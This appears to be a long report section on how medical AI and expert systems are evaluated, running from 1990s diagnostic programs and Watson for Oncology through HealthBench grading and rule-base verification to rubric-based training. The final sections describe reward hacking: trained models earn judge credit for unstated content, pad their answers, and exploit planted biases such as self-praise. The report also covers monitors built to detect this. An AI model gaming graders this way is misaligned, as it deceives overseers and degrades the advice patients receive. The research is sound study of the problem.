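By the 1990s, companies were selling programs that suggested diagnoses across all of internal medicine. Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994) tested four of them in *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems*. Ten expert clinicians wrote up 105 difficult cases based on real patients, and the programs and the experts each produced a list of possible diagnoses. Each program came up with the correct diagnosis in between 52 and 71 per cent of cases.

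On average, the programs suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses that the experts had thought reasonable, and the experts considered only 19 to 37 per cent of the programs' suggestions relevant. Yet each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but agreed were relevant once they saw them. A study that only checked the programs against the experts' original lists would have counted those as errors. R1's experts had likewise remembered some things only when the program's output reminded them.

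Berner and colleagues concluded that the programs were suitable for physicians who could use the relevant suggestions and ignore the others. They didn't test whether physicians could do this, so their study measured correctness and agreement but not benefit.

IBM's Watson for Oncology shows that hospitals will adopt a system supported mainly by evidence that it agrees with doctors. Hospitals in several countries used it in the 2010s to recommend cancer treatments. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained it, and much of the published evidence for it came from "concordance" studies, which counted how often its recommendations matched those of local doctors.

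The best-known of these is *Watson for Oncology and Breast Cancer Treatment Recommendations*, by Somashekhar and colleagues (2018). It compared the program with a panel of specialists in Bengaluru, India, on 638 breast cancer cases and reported 93 per cent agreement. It counted a case as agreement if the panel's choice was among the treatments Watson either recommended or listed "for consideration". Because some of the panel's decisions were up to two years old, the panel reviewed cases again, without seeing Watson's answers, to allow for newer treatments. It reviewed only the cases where it had disagreed with Watson, so this second review could raise the rate of agreement but not lower it.

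Results elsewhere varied widely. Zhou and colleagues (2019) compared Watson's recommendations with doctors' decisions in China and found 96 per cent agreement for ovarian cancer and 12 per cent for stomach cancer, which doctors in China often treat differently from doctors in the US. These figures mainly reflect how closely local practice resembled that of Sloan Kettering, and we can't tell from them which treatment would have kept more patients alive.

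Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site STAT reported in 2017 that IBM had published no research on how Watson affected patients. A year later they reported that, according to internal IBM documents, Watson's training had used a small number of invented cases and only one or two specialists for each type of cancer. In one test case, Watson recommended that a man with severe bleeding take a drug that carried a warning about severe bleeding.

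If a company trains a model on criteria from its own experts and then asks the same experts to approve the answers, their approval would show that the training had worked. It would be poor evidence that the experts' preferences were right, because those preferences determined both the training and the test. Using different experts for the test helps a little, and comparing medical answers with what later happened to patients helps much more.

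### HealthBench and its grader

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in May 2025, replaces the panel's overall verdict with verdicts on many separate criteria. 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, each criterion worth between -10 and 10 points. GPT-4.1 grades each answer against the criteria, and the answer's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum possible.

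The score therefore measures agreement with physicians only indirectly. It depends on whether the physicians wrote the right criteria and whether GPT-4.1 applies them as a physician would. OpenAI tested the second of these by having physicians decide whether answers met 34 general criteria and comparing their decisions with GPT-4.1's. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) count 60,896 decisions by the physicians in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*.

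The physicians answered "met" 77 per cent of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would have a misleadingly high agreement rate of 77 per cent. OpenAI therefore compared GPT-4.1 with the physicians using macro F1. This measure is the average of two scores, one for "met" decisions and one for "not met" decisions, each based on how many the grader got right and how many it missed. A grader that always answered "met" would score 0.44 because it would never identify a failure. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. In October 2026, *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the check on a sample of the same data and got 0.707.

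OpenAI concluded that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. A smaller comparison in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, was less favourable. It tested graders on 52 of the original cases. Their agreement with physicians scored between 0.667 and 0.674, while the physicians' agreement with each other scored 0.728. With so few cases, the gap may be due to chance.

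Agreeing as well as physicians do with each other is not a very high standard. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split on 22.5 per cent of the decisions that more than one of them had made. As with MYCIN's evaluators, differences in strictness explained very little of the variation in their verdicts (2.4 per cent). The criterion they were applying explained 15.8 per cent, and the remaining 81.8 per cent depended on the particular case. The physicians mostly agreed about answers that were clearly good or clearly bad, and split on the borderline ones.

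The odds that they disagreed also more than doubled when the conversation left out something they needed to know. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. Writers of test cases could therefore reduce the disagreement somewhat by including more information, but Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that missing information explains only about 3 per cent of it.

Agreement among physicians doesn't establish how often they are right, because they learn from the same textbooks and their mistakes are probably not independent. In a simple model where every decision has a right answer and physicians make mistakes independently, two who agree 77.5 per cent of the time would each be right about 87 per cent of the time. But if they had all learned the same outdated advice, they would agree more often because they would make the same mistakes. A judge model trained on the same textbooks might well agree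 with them.

The score for a single answer is also quite imprecise. When two physicians in the *JHealthBench-L* study applied the same criteria to 78 cases, their scores differed by an average of 0.235, where full marks is 1. Such differences largely cancel out over thousands of answers, so HealthBench can still show that one model meets more criteria than another, but not whether a particular answer was good enough to give to a patient.

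A check on one set of answers also does not necessarily carry over to another. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, had two groups of physicians judge answers from 11 models. Agreement between the groups was poor in about 6 per cent of cases for the three models they agreed on best, but in over 28 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. A company that tests its model grader on an older system's answers may therefore be wrong about how well it grades a newer system's. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), which tested model graders on essays, biology and safety tasks, recommends checking a grader against experts in the field before using it. That check needs to be repeated whenever the answers change much, especially after training, which can teach a model to write worse answers that the grader approves.

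### Tests with a known diagnosis

Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a system that has a language model play a panel of five doctors, faces a test where each case has a published diagnosis. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, built it from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*:

1. The system, or a human physician, reads two or three sentences about a patient.
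2. It asks questions and orders tests. A second model, which has the full case file, reveals only what the question or test would have shown. If the file doesn't contain a result, this model makes up a plausible one.
3. When the system commits to a diagnosis, a judge model compares it with the published one on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

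Physicians checked both supporting models. They read 508 of the replies to questions and flagged eight, none of which gave away the diagnosis. They also graded 112 diagnoses themselves and disagreed with the judge model on five, usually because they thought it was too strict. That is much closer agreement than on HealthBench, probably because it is easier to decide whether two diagnoses match than whether an answer explains something adequately.

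*Science* published the latest results for MAI-DxO in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO was right on 83 per cent of the *New England Journal* cases. Physicians were right on 36 per cent with access to textbooks and online references, and on 22 per cent without. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 per cent and physicians 47.

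These results measure correctness, and the differences are far too large to come from a quirk of the judge model. The physicians worked alone, while a hospital would normally bring in specialists, so the results don't mean that hospitals get two thirds of such cases wrong. Because the journal chooses cases with a definite and often surprising answer, these cases can't show how often the system would suspect a rare disease in somebody with an ordinary cold. The emergency cases come closer to showing that. Some of the published cases may have been in the models' training data, so Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 most recent ones as a separate test.

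The simulated patient also answers every clear question accurately and in clinical language, unlike the members of the public in the experiment by Bean, Payne and colleagues.

Microsoft plans to try the system with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who see the same patients independently. The trial will show how well the system works with real patients, but the comparison as described again measures agreement with physicians.

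### Evidence from patients

Beth Israel had already supplied cases for another study, published in *Science* in April 2026. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that researchers gave an OpenAI model the records of past emergency patients and asked for a diagnosis at several points in their stay. On arrival, when information was scarcest, the model got the diagnosis exactly or nearly right in 67 per cent of 76 cases, against 55 per cent for a physician. The records were real and untidy, but the hospital had already treated the patients, so the study could measure whether the model's diagnoses were correct but not whether using it would benefit patients. A summary for doctors by epocrates recommends treating such models as an additional opinion until somebody has tested them on patients as they arrive.

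*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) went further by studying a model in use during consultations in Nairobi. OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs a chain of clinics, gave some clinicians a tool that read their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

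The study is good evidence that the tool changed what clinicians did in ways other physicians approved of. But it still measures agreement, because the reviewers decided what counted as an error. Among patients whose clinician had the tool, 3.8 per cent said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference small enough to be chance.

The tool may well have helped patients. Most people who visit a clinic get better anyway, so any improvement would be small and hard to detect. If the true rates were 3.8 and 4.3 per cent, a study would need about 25,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

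Benefit is easier to measure when patients are likely to stay ill without help. Heinz and colleagues (2025) ran a trial of Therabot, a mental health chatbot, with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Like the expert-tuned models, Therabot was trained on material written by experts, but its developers trained it to imitate example conversations instead of using a grader. Half of the participants got access immediately and half joined a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen by about half on average among those using Therabot, clearly more than among those waiting.

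The trial measured how patients felt, which a panel could not have learned by reading Therabot's messages. It doesn't show how much the experts' conversations contributed, because the other group got no chatbot. Comparing Therabot with a general-purpose model would answer that. A model trained on rubrics could be tested the same way, by giving half the patients the tuned model and half the original and seeing which group does better.

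## Which errors can be found by checking the rules or criteria themselves?

Verification checks the text of a rule base or rubric for contradictions, repetition and gaps. Unlike patient trials and expert panels, it doesn't require a working system or a supply of cases, so it can catch some mistakes before anybody runs the program. It can't show that the advice is good. In the 1980s, researchers automated much of this checking for rule bases.

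### Filling in the table

ONCOCIN was a Stanford program that advised doctors on cancer patients in experimental treatment programmes. Its rules covered decisions such as when to lower a drug's dose. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982) describes a program that Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe built to check these rules while the team was still writing them.

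The checker collects all the rules that set the same quantity in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one drug combination. It lists the conditions those rules mention, makes a table of every combination of their values, and works out which rules apply to each combination.

Here is an invented example in which the dose depends on the patient's white cell count, which has three possible values, and on recent radiotherapy, which has two. That makes six combinations, and the expert has supplied five rules:

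| White cell count | No recent radiotherapy | Recent radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Rule 1: full dose | Rule 2: 75% |
| Low | Rule 3: 75% | Rule 4: 50% |
| Very low | Rule 5: no drug | |

The empty cell means a rule is missing. The expert may have thought it too obvious to mention that these patients should get no drug either, but without a rule the program cannot conclude this.

Suppose somebody adds rule 6, which gives 75 per cent of the dose to anyone with a low count. Rule 3 becomes unnecessary, because rule 6 gives the same result in every case that rule 3 covers. Suwa and colleagues call this subsumption. (Two rules that apply in the same situation and give the same result are redundant.) Rule 6 also conflicts with rule 4, since a patient with a low count and recent radiotherapy now qualifies for both 75 and 50 per cent. ONCOCIN stopped at the first rule that succeeded, so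 the dose would depend on which rule it tried first. R1's interpreter would have applied the narrower rule, so in R1 rule 4 could have been a deliberate exception to rule 6.

Suwa and colleagues print an example with seven rules for the drug Cytoxan and three conditions with two possible values each, which makes eight combinations. The checker found no faults in the four combinations where the patient's blood counts allowed a normal dose, but it found a fault in each of the four where the counts called for a lower dose. Two had no rule, one had two identical rules, and in the last, one rule reduced the dose because of the blood counts and another did not.

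Each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations in a table, so ten conditions give 1,024 and twenty give over a million. ONCOCIN's tables stayed small because each covered one quantity in one context. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992) point out in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* that dividing the rules by quantity doesn't work for every rule base. In two of theirs, over 90 per cent of the rules set the same quantity, so doing so would hardly have helped.

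Many combinations are also impossible. The 1984 version of the ONCOCIN paper, *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, gives pregnant men and alcoholic infants as examples. An expert therefore has to decide which of the checker's reports matter. Even a false alarm could be useful. When the checker proposed a rule for a meaningless combination, the team realised that several of its yes-or-no conditions were really different values of a single condition.

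### What the checks found

In ONCOCIN, the checker found missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicting and redundant rules, usually because a rule had the wrong context and so was in the wrong table. Suwa and colleagues don't report how many of each it found.

CHECK, a program from the aerospace company Lockheed, looked for more kinds of fault, including circular chains of rules and conclusions the system can never reach. In *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (1987), Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues say they used it on a wide variety of rule bases and that it can catch many programming errors before testing begins. But Preece and colleagues found no examples from real rule bases in the papers on CHECK, so it is hard to judge how much CHECK caught.

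The evidence is better for a later checker, COVER. In *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification* (1994), Preece and Shinghal ran it on five systems that their developers had already tested and delivered to users. Preece's later survey, *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering* (2001), gives anomaly counts for four of them, which total 118. More than half of the anomalies were in DISPLAN, a care-planning program of about 400 rules for Britain's health service.

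Some of these errors were plain mistakes. A NASA program for diagnosing faults in an astronaut's manoeuvring unit had a rule that applied only if the automatic attitude hold was off and the gyroscope was on. That combination was impossible, so the program could never use the rule. The rule should have required the attitude hold to be on.

Other errors came from rules that look sensible when read separately. Under one DISPLAN rule, a homeless patient would not be going home, and under another, every category in the home assessment was irrelevant for that patient. "Going home" was one of those categories, so the program could conclude both "no" and "irrelevant" for it.

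COVER also raised false alarms. It reported that a Bell Canada program had no rule for the case where the user has replaced a fuse that has not blown, which nobody would do. Preece and Shinghal found that reports of missing rules were among the least likely to point to a real error, because the developers had often left those cases out on purpose.

To find out what share of errors such checks catch, researchers have to know how many there are, so they put some in deliberately. Preece describes three experiments of this kind:

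- In a 41-rule program about chip manufacturing, a simple checker found between 19 and 38 per cent of the faults, depending on the stage of development at which the researchers had introduced them. Running test cases based on the program's requirements found between 62 and 92 per cent. But the program was small enough to test completely, which is rare.
- In two programs for nuclear power, people using a checker found almost twice as many faults as people who only read the rules, and took 18 per cent less time.
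- In a 207-rule program for diagnosing aerospace faults, two checkers and a tool that generated test cases together found at least 61 per cent of the faults. More than one tool found fewer than 29 per cent of the faults detected, so each was catching things that the others missed.

These small studies covered quite different programs, and Preece warns against combining their results. Still, the studies suggest that it is worth checking the rules as well as testing the program, and that reading through the rules is a poor substitute for either.

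None of these checks would detect a rule that is consistent but medically wrong. Preece writes in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* that checkers "have no access to semantic knowledge about the real world". If rule 5 in the invented table gave a full dose to patients with very low counts, and somebody filled the empty cell with a full dose too, the table would be complete and consistent but dangerous. The table also has columns only for conditions that some rule mentions, so if kidney function matters to the dose and no expert has brought it up, there is no empty cell to show that it is missing.

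### What a checker can look for in a rubric

A rubric is also a list of short statements, but checking it for missing rules finds nothing. The warfarin rubric has four criteria, each either true or false of an answer, and the formula gives a score to all 16 combinations, leaving no gaps. If the expert forgot a criterion, you can't tell from the rubric alone.

Those scores can still be in the wrong order, because an answer that tells the father to stop his warfarin can outscore a harmless one that only names paracetamol. If the fault's weight has size $w$ (currently 5), a dangerous answer that does everything else right scores $10/(10+w)$, and the harmless one scores $(3+w)/(10+w)$. The harmless answer therefore scores higher only if $w$ is more than 7. For the dangerous answer to score below every harmless one, even one that says nothing useful, $w$ has to be more than 10, the total of the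 positive weights. A short program could make this comparison for thousands of rubrics and list the faults that good content can outweigh.

Criteria can also contradict each other. Suppose the expert adds 3 points for stating a dose of paracetamol, and a colleague adds 2 points for not stating one. The weights now total 20, but no answer can score more than 18/20 = 0.90. Training will favour stating the dose because it earns more, so the colleague's criterion only reduces the advantage of stating it from 3 points to 1. An expert can catch this by trying to write one answer that earns full marks.

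Contradictions between rubrics are harder to judge. One rubric may reward stating a dose and another penalise it, perhaps because one question came from a nurse and the other from a worried daughter. The conditions in a rule base would show whether two conflicting rules could apply to the same case, but criteria have no conditions, so somebody has to read both questions to tell whether the rubrics really conflict.

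Overlapping criteria do more harm in a rubric than redundant rules did in ONCOCIN. Suwa and colleagues note that redundancy is often harmless when the first successful rule determines the result, but that a system which adds up evidence counts the same evidence twice. A rubric always adds up points. Suppose the expert gives another 5 points for saying that ibuprofen is a bad idea for someone on warfarin, which nearly every answer that warns of bleeding will also say. The dangerous answer that gets everything else right then scores 15/20 = 0.75 instead of 10/15 = 0.67. The dangerous advice now loses a quarter of the marks instead of a third, although nobody decided to treat it more leniently.

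A compound criterion combines things that an answer can do separately. If the expert merges the bleeding warning and the referral to a pharmacist into one criterion worth 7 points, an answer that gives only the warning should earn nothing. A lenient judge model may give it all 7, and training will then reward answers that leave out the referral. A program can flag every criterion that contains "and", though some of these will require only one thing.

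Ambiguity is harder to find by reading the criteria. "The answer names paracetamol as the usual alternative" seems clear until an answer uses "acetaminophen", the American name for the same drug, or describes paracetamol as something that "might be an option". The experts who applied PRBench's criteria disagreed fairly often, even though every criterion was supposed to be objective. In the HealthBench data, disagreement depended mostly on the case, so rewording the criteria would probably remove only some of it. The best way to find an ambiguous criterion is to have two people apply it to the same real answers.

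PRBench also gives a rough idea of how common faulty criteria are. Its reviewers did not accept about 6 per cent of the criteria as justified, or about one per rubric, since each task has nearly 18. The figure doesn't show how often criteria contradict or duplicate each other. It also comes from people reading the criteria, which Preece considers arguably the least reliable way to check a rule base.

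A rubric, like a rule base, can pass all these checks and still be wrong. For example, the rubric that awards 4 points for explaining how "immulcifiers" work is consistent.

### Why a clean rubric guarantees less

If the checker finds no conflict in ONCOCIN's table for a drug, no patient can qualify for two different doses of it under those rules. This holds even for patients nobody has thought of, provided the interpreter works, because ONCOCIN applies the same rules the checker examined.

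If a rubric has no defects, an accurate judge model will score the answers to its question as the expert intended. The trained model still might not give a high-scoring answer to that question, let alone to a new one. The model that Rezaei and colleagues trained on experts' criteria still lost most of the marks on new problems, and checking the training rubrics more carefully would not have shown which criteria it would fail.

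A single defective rubric also does less damage than a single defective rule. A wrong rule in ONCOCIN affected every patient who met its conditions, whereas one bad rubric among 12,000 may make no noticeable difference to the model. Defects repeated across many rubrics are more serious. If every expert follows a template that gives dangerous advice a weight of -5, training will repeatedly reward answers that contain such advice but offset the penalty with points for good content. A company with limited time for checking should therefore look for recurring defects across its rubrics before it refines individual ones.

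### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Much stronger guarantees are possible for some kinds of software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Such proofs had previously taken experts years.

The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see if any make it crash. These tests cover only the inputs they try. According to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* ("Anthropic develops a technique for formally verifying existing software with AI", 2026), on the Russian technology site OpenNET, the team automatically converted existing tests into formal statements of what the program must do. Claude then wrote proofs that no input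 up to 64 MB would make the program fail. The proofs run to about 180 million lines in a language that a computer can check. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that the programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs cover only 239 specified entry points into the libraries' code, and they assume a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux.

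Unlike a check on a rubric, these proofs cover what people will run, which is the compiled code. But a library that never crashes may still produce the wrong output. To rule that out, somebody has to state formally what the right output is. That was possible for zlib, a compression method used in the Linux kernel, because it has a published standard. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the kernel's version follows this standard.

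Researchers had tried to prove properties of expert systems too. By 1994, most of their successes were with toy problems such as noughts and crosses or packing groceries into bags, and Preece names the lack of formal requirements as a serious difficulty. Language models have made proofs much easier to write, but proving that a model gives good advice about painkillers would still require a formal definition of good advice.

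Developers can sometimes state formally what a system must never do, even when nobody can define the best answer. Preece's example is a program for loading vehicles, which must never produce a load so unbalanced that it endangers the people operating the vehicle. A company with a medical model could likewise write down the maximum daily dose of each common drug and have ordinary code block any answer that recommends more. This would work only when the code correctly identified the drug and dose in the text, but unlike a criterion in a rubric, the limit would apply to every answer the model gives.

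## What changes when a model is optimised against the criteria?

When six experts checked R1's diagrams in 1979, their opinions had no direct effect on the program. Its rules changed only when a person edited them, and R1 had no mechanism for testing which diagrams the experts would accept.

When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model against a judge model in their medical experiments, the model wrote 16 answers to every prompt on each pass, so the judge scored about a million answers in all. If a judge gives points for something worthless, a few of those answers will probably contain it, and the model will learn to do it more often.

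The nearest 1980s equivalent to optimising a model against criteria was a builder adjusting the rules until a program got a known set of cases right. If McDermott had rerun the corrected R1 on its 50 test orders, it would presumably have passed them all, yet in the factories it got about one order in four wrong. Statisticians call this overfitting, which means that a system fits the cases its builders worked from better than it fits new ones. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) also describes the exploitation of rubrics as overfitting. A rubric is one estimate of what a good answer needs, and the model fits the flaws in that estimate as well as the parts that are right.

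Fitting R1 to its 50 test orders would have differed from exploiting a grader in two ways. R1's diagrams for those orders would have been right, because experts had checked every one, but a model that exploits a grader can give bad answers that score well even on its training prompts. R1's builder would also have had to write the rules that fitted it to the test. A colleague could have found a rule in the rule base that applied only to order 17, whereas training spreads whatever a model learns over billions of parameters.

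### Credit for things the answer does not say

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of a rising score comes from exploiting the judge model. They trained copies of one model on medical questions and on science questions, using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and then a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) for each subject. Every 25 training steps, they tested the current version on 300 test prompts. Three more capable reference judges that had no influence on the training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then applied the same criteria to the same answers.

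The team's measure, the exploitation rate, covers only what the model has just learned. It starts from the criteria that the training judge accepts now but rejected 25 steps earlier, and gives the share of them, by weight, that all three reference judges reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, N_k\, J_k}{\sum_k w_k\, N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge has newly accepted the criterion and 0 otherwise, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three reference judges reject it and 0 otherwise. The sums run over all criteria of all test prompts.

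Suppose the training judge newly accepts 100 criteria of equal weight, and every reference judge rejects the same 65 of them. The exploitation rate is then 0.65. If those 65 were worth 1 point each and the other 35 were worth 5 points each, the rate would be 65/240, or about 0.27. The measure is deliberately conservative because a criterion counts as exploited only if every reference judge rejects it.

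With the weak judge, the medical rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training, and the science rate from 63 to 75 per cent. By the end, about two thirds of the new credit on medical questions was for things that none of the three reference judges found in the answers. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15 and 21 per cent for medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent for science, with no upward trend. When the team used the weak judge to train larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate rose by about as much as it had for the 7-billion-parameter model.

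The two sets of scores also moved apart. On the medical questions, the weak judge's scores kept rising until the end of training or very near it. The reference judges' average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by about halfway through, then slipped to 0.36.

The rise in the exploitation rate is better evidence of hacking than its level. A judge model that made mistakes at random would also have a fairly high rate, because many of the criteria it had just started to accept would be ones where its verdict flipped by accident. The reference judges make mistakes too. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical experts' pass-or-fail decisions, the strong training judge scored 80.2 out of 100 for agreement, and the three reference judges scored between 79.7 and 80.9. Some of the 15 to 21 per cent is therefore probably the reference judges' error. A climb from 39 to 65 per cent is much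 harder to explain by such error, since the judges and the questions stayed the same throughout.

To find out how the training judges went wrong, the team had GPT-5.4 write a sentence about each of 53,447 mistaken credits and sorted the results. There were three kinds of mistake, illustrated here with invented answers to the warfarin question:

- The criterion asks for several things, and the judge accepts only some of them (36.0 per cent), as a lenient judge might if the bleeding warning and the referral were one criterion.
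- The judge credits something that the answer only implies (34.6 per cent). An answer says to avoid ibuprofen, and the judge gives it the points for warning about bleeding, which it never mentions.
- The judge accepts a statement on the right topic that isn't the required one (29.4 per cent). An answer says that ibuprofen can upset the stomach, and it gets the points for the bleeding warning.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind of mistake were nearly the same. A developer can prevent many of the mistakes over compound criteria by splitting each criterion in two before training starts. The other mistakes depend on how accurately the judge model reads.

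### Full marks for a worse answer

Even a perfect judge model can only apply the criteria it has. Suppose an answer to the warfarin question warns about ibuprofen, names paracetamol, recommends asking a pharmacist, and then adds that naproxen is safe too. Naproxen is in the same drug family as ibuprofen and also raises the risk of bleeding, but none of the four criteria mentions it, so the answer scores 15/15.

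Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in the medical model they had trained with the strong judge. They compared its answers to 500 prompts with those of the original model. When the three reference judges used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts. When the same three judges compared the answers without the rubrics, they preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent. Their average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

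| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. They also contained more false statements, apparently because they contained more statements of every kind. The share of statements that were false was almost unrelated to how many of the rubric's content criteria an answer met.

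Even without a rubric, the judges were instructed to rate conciseness, count false claims and pay special attention to factual correctness, so a long answer lost marks for both its length and its extra errors. Somebody who wanted a thorough answer might have minded the length less, but a worried daughter still has to find the advice about ibuprofen among everything else, and an extra false statement can do harm however many true ones surround it.

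The likely cause is that the criteria mostly rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Criteria of this kind carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while those about avoiding errors and unwanted content carried 8.6 per cent. This imbalance is understandable, because someone writing a rubric can list what an answer should include but not every way it might go wrong. During training, the share of criteria for including something that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share for avoiding faults fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent.

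This evidence is only correlational. To show that the imbalance caused the decline, the team would have to change the weights and retrain, which they suggest as a next step. They also trained each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. Their reference judges are all language models and may make the same mistakes as the judge models being checked.

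The criteria came from RubricHub, which generates its rubrics automatically, so experts didn't write them either. Physicians' criteria seem to be better at detecting the damage. In HealthBench, they give 22.5 per cent of the weight to avoiding faults. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench's questions, judges with and without the rubric chose the same answer on 58.5 per cent of the prompts with a clear winner, up from 27.8 per cent. The answers had also deteriorated less, with the overall rating falling by 0.24 instead of 1.02. But the model was still the one trained on RubricHub's criteria, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if it had been trained on the physicians' criteria.

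Using one rubric to check another carries a risk. On HealthBench's own scoring, the model trained with the strong judge improved from 0.214 to 0.316, and even the one trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 and finished at 0.277. Anyone who looked only at those scores would conclude that both models had become much better at giving medical advice. But HealthBench also gives most of its weight to content, so it rewards some of the same padding.

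### Biases planted on purpose

A real judge model has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one the model in training is exploiting, or when it started. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted known biases. One judge model scored each answer against its rubric, and another added 0.5 to the score if the answer contained a single irrelevant feature. They tested four such features: certain words, phrases that bless the reader, praise for the answer itself, and a certain layout. They trained a four-billion-parameter model with each feature on health questions and, separately, on prompts that test whether a model follows instructions, for eight training runs in total.

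In six of the eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus while its score without the bonus levelled off or fell. It never learned to collect the bonus for blessings in the instruction-following prompts or for layout in the health questions, perhaps because those features were too rare there for the model to come across them.

| Planted bias | Prompts | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio |
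|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | Health | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | Health | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Layout | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Health | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio is the odds that a good answer had the feature divided by the odds that a bad one did, measured over the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun. For self-praise it was a little over a half, so answers containing self-praise tended to be worse, and training for quality discouraged it at first. Blessings and particular words were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, so the model could start using them early without losing points elsewhere.

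Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they made the bonus larger or smaller. If it holds for real judges, a model will first exploit the biases that look most like good work. A short trial run would also miss some of them. A developer who stopped after 300 steps would have seen no sign of the self-praise problem in either set of prompts.

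Training with a planted bias could leave the model worse than it was before training. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with no planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to find the step in the training logs where hacking began. It could see the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not which bias the team had planted. Its best version was off by 20 steps on average, while two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. The agent had an advantage because it could compare early answers with late ones. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. A planted bonus for one feature is probably also easier to spot than a real judge's slight, overlapping preferences.

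### Better judges and fewer steps

The most direct remedy is a better judge model. Mahmoud and colleagues had judges without the rubrics rate overall quality, and found that replacing the weak judge with the strong one in training cut the decline from 2.26 to 0.95 points for medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 for science. But the original model still scored higher than the trained one in all four cases. Better judges also cost more, and training has to run the judge on every answer.

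Stopping earlier is cheaper, if the developer knows when to stop. The training judge's score doesn't show when, because with a weak judge it keeps rising while the answers get worse. Mahmoud and colleagues found a better signal, a measure of how far a model has absorbed its rubrics. It compares the likelihood of the same answers with and without the rubric in the model's instructions. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the reference judges' score. Developers can compute it from the model and the rubrics, without an outside judge. But it tracks how well the answers meet the rubric, so it doesn't detect harm that the rubric doesn't mention.

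In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to slow the decline instead. At each training step, their method ignores a random 30 to 50 per cent of each rubric's criteria but keeps at least three. It scores all the answers to a prompt against the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. The idea is that a trick for satisfying one criterion raises the score only on steps that include that criterion, whereas a thorough answer scores well on any selection.

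They trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark the answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. These are the stronger judge's scores for the largest model, with half the criteria ignored:

| Training | Best score at any point | Average over steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, all criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 |
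| Medicine, with dropout | 31.5 | 30.1 |
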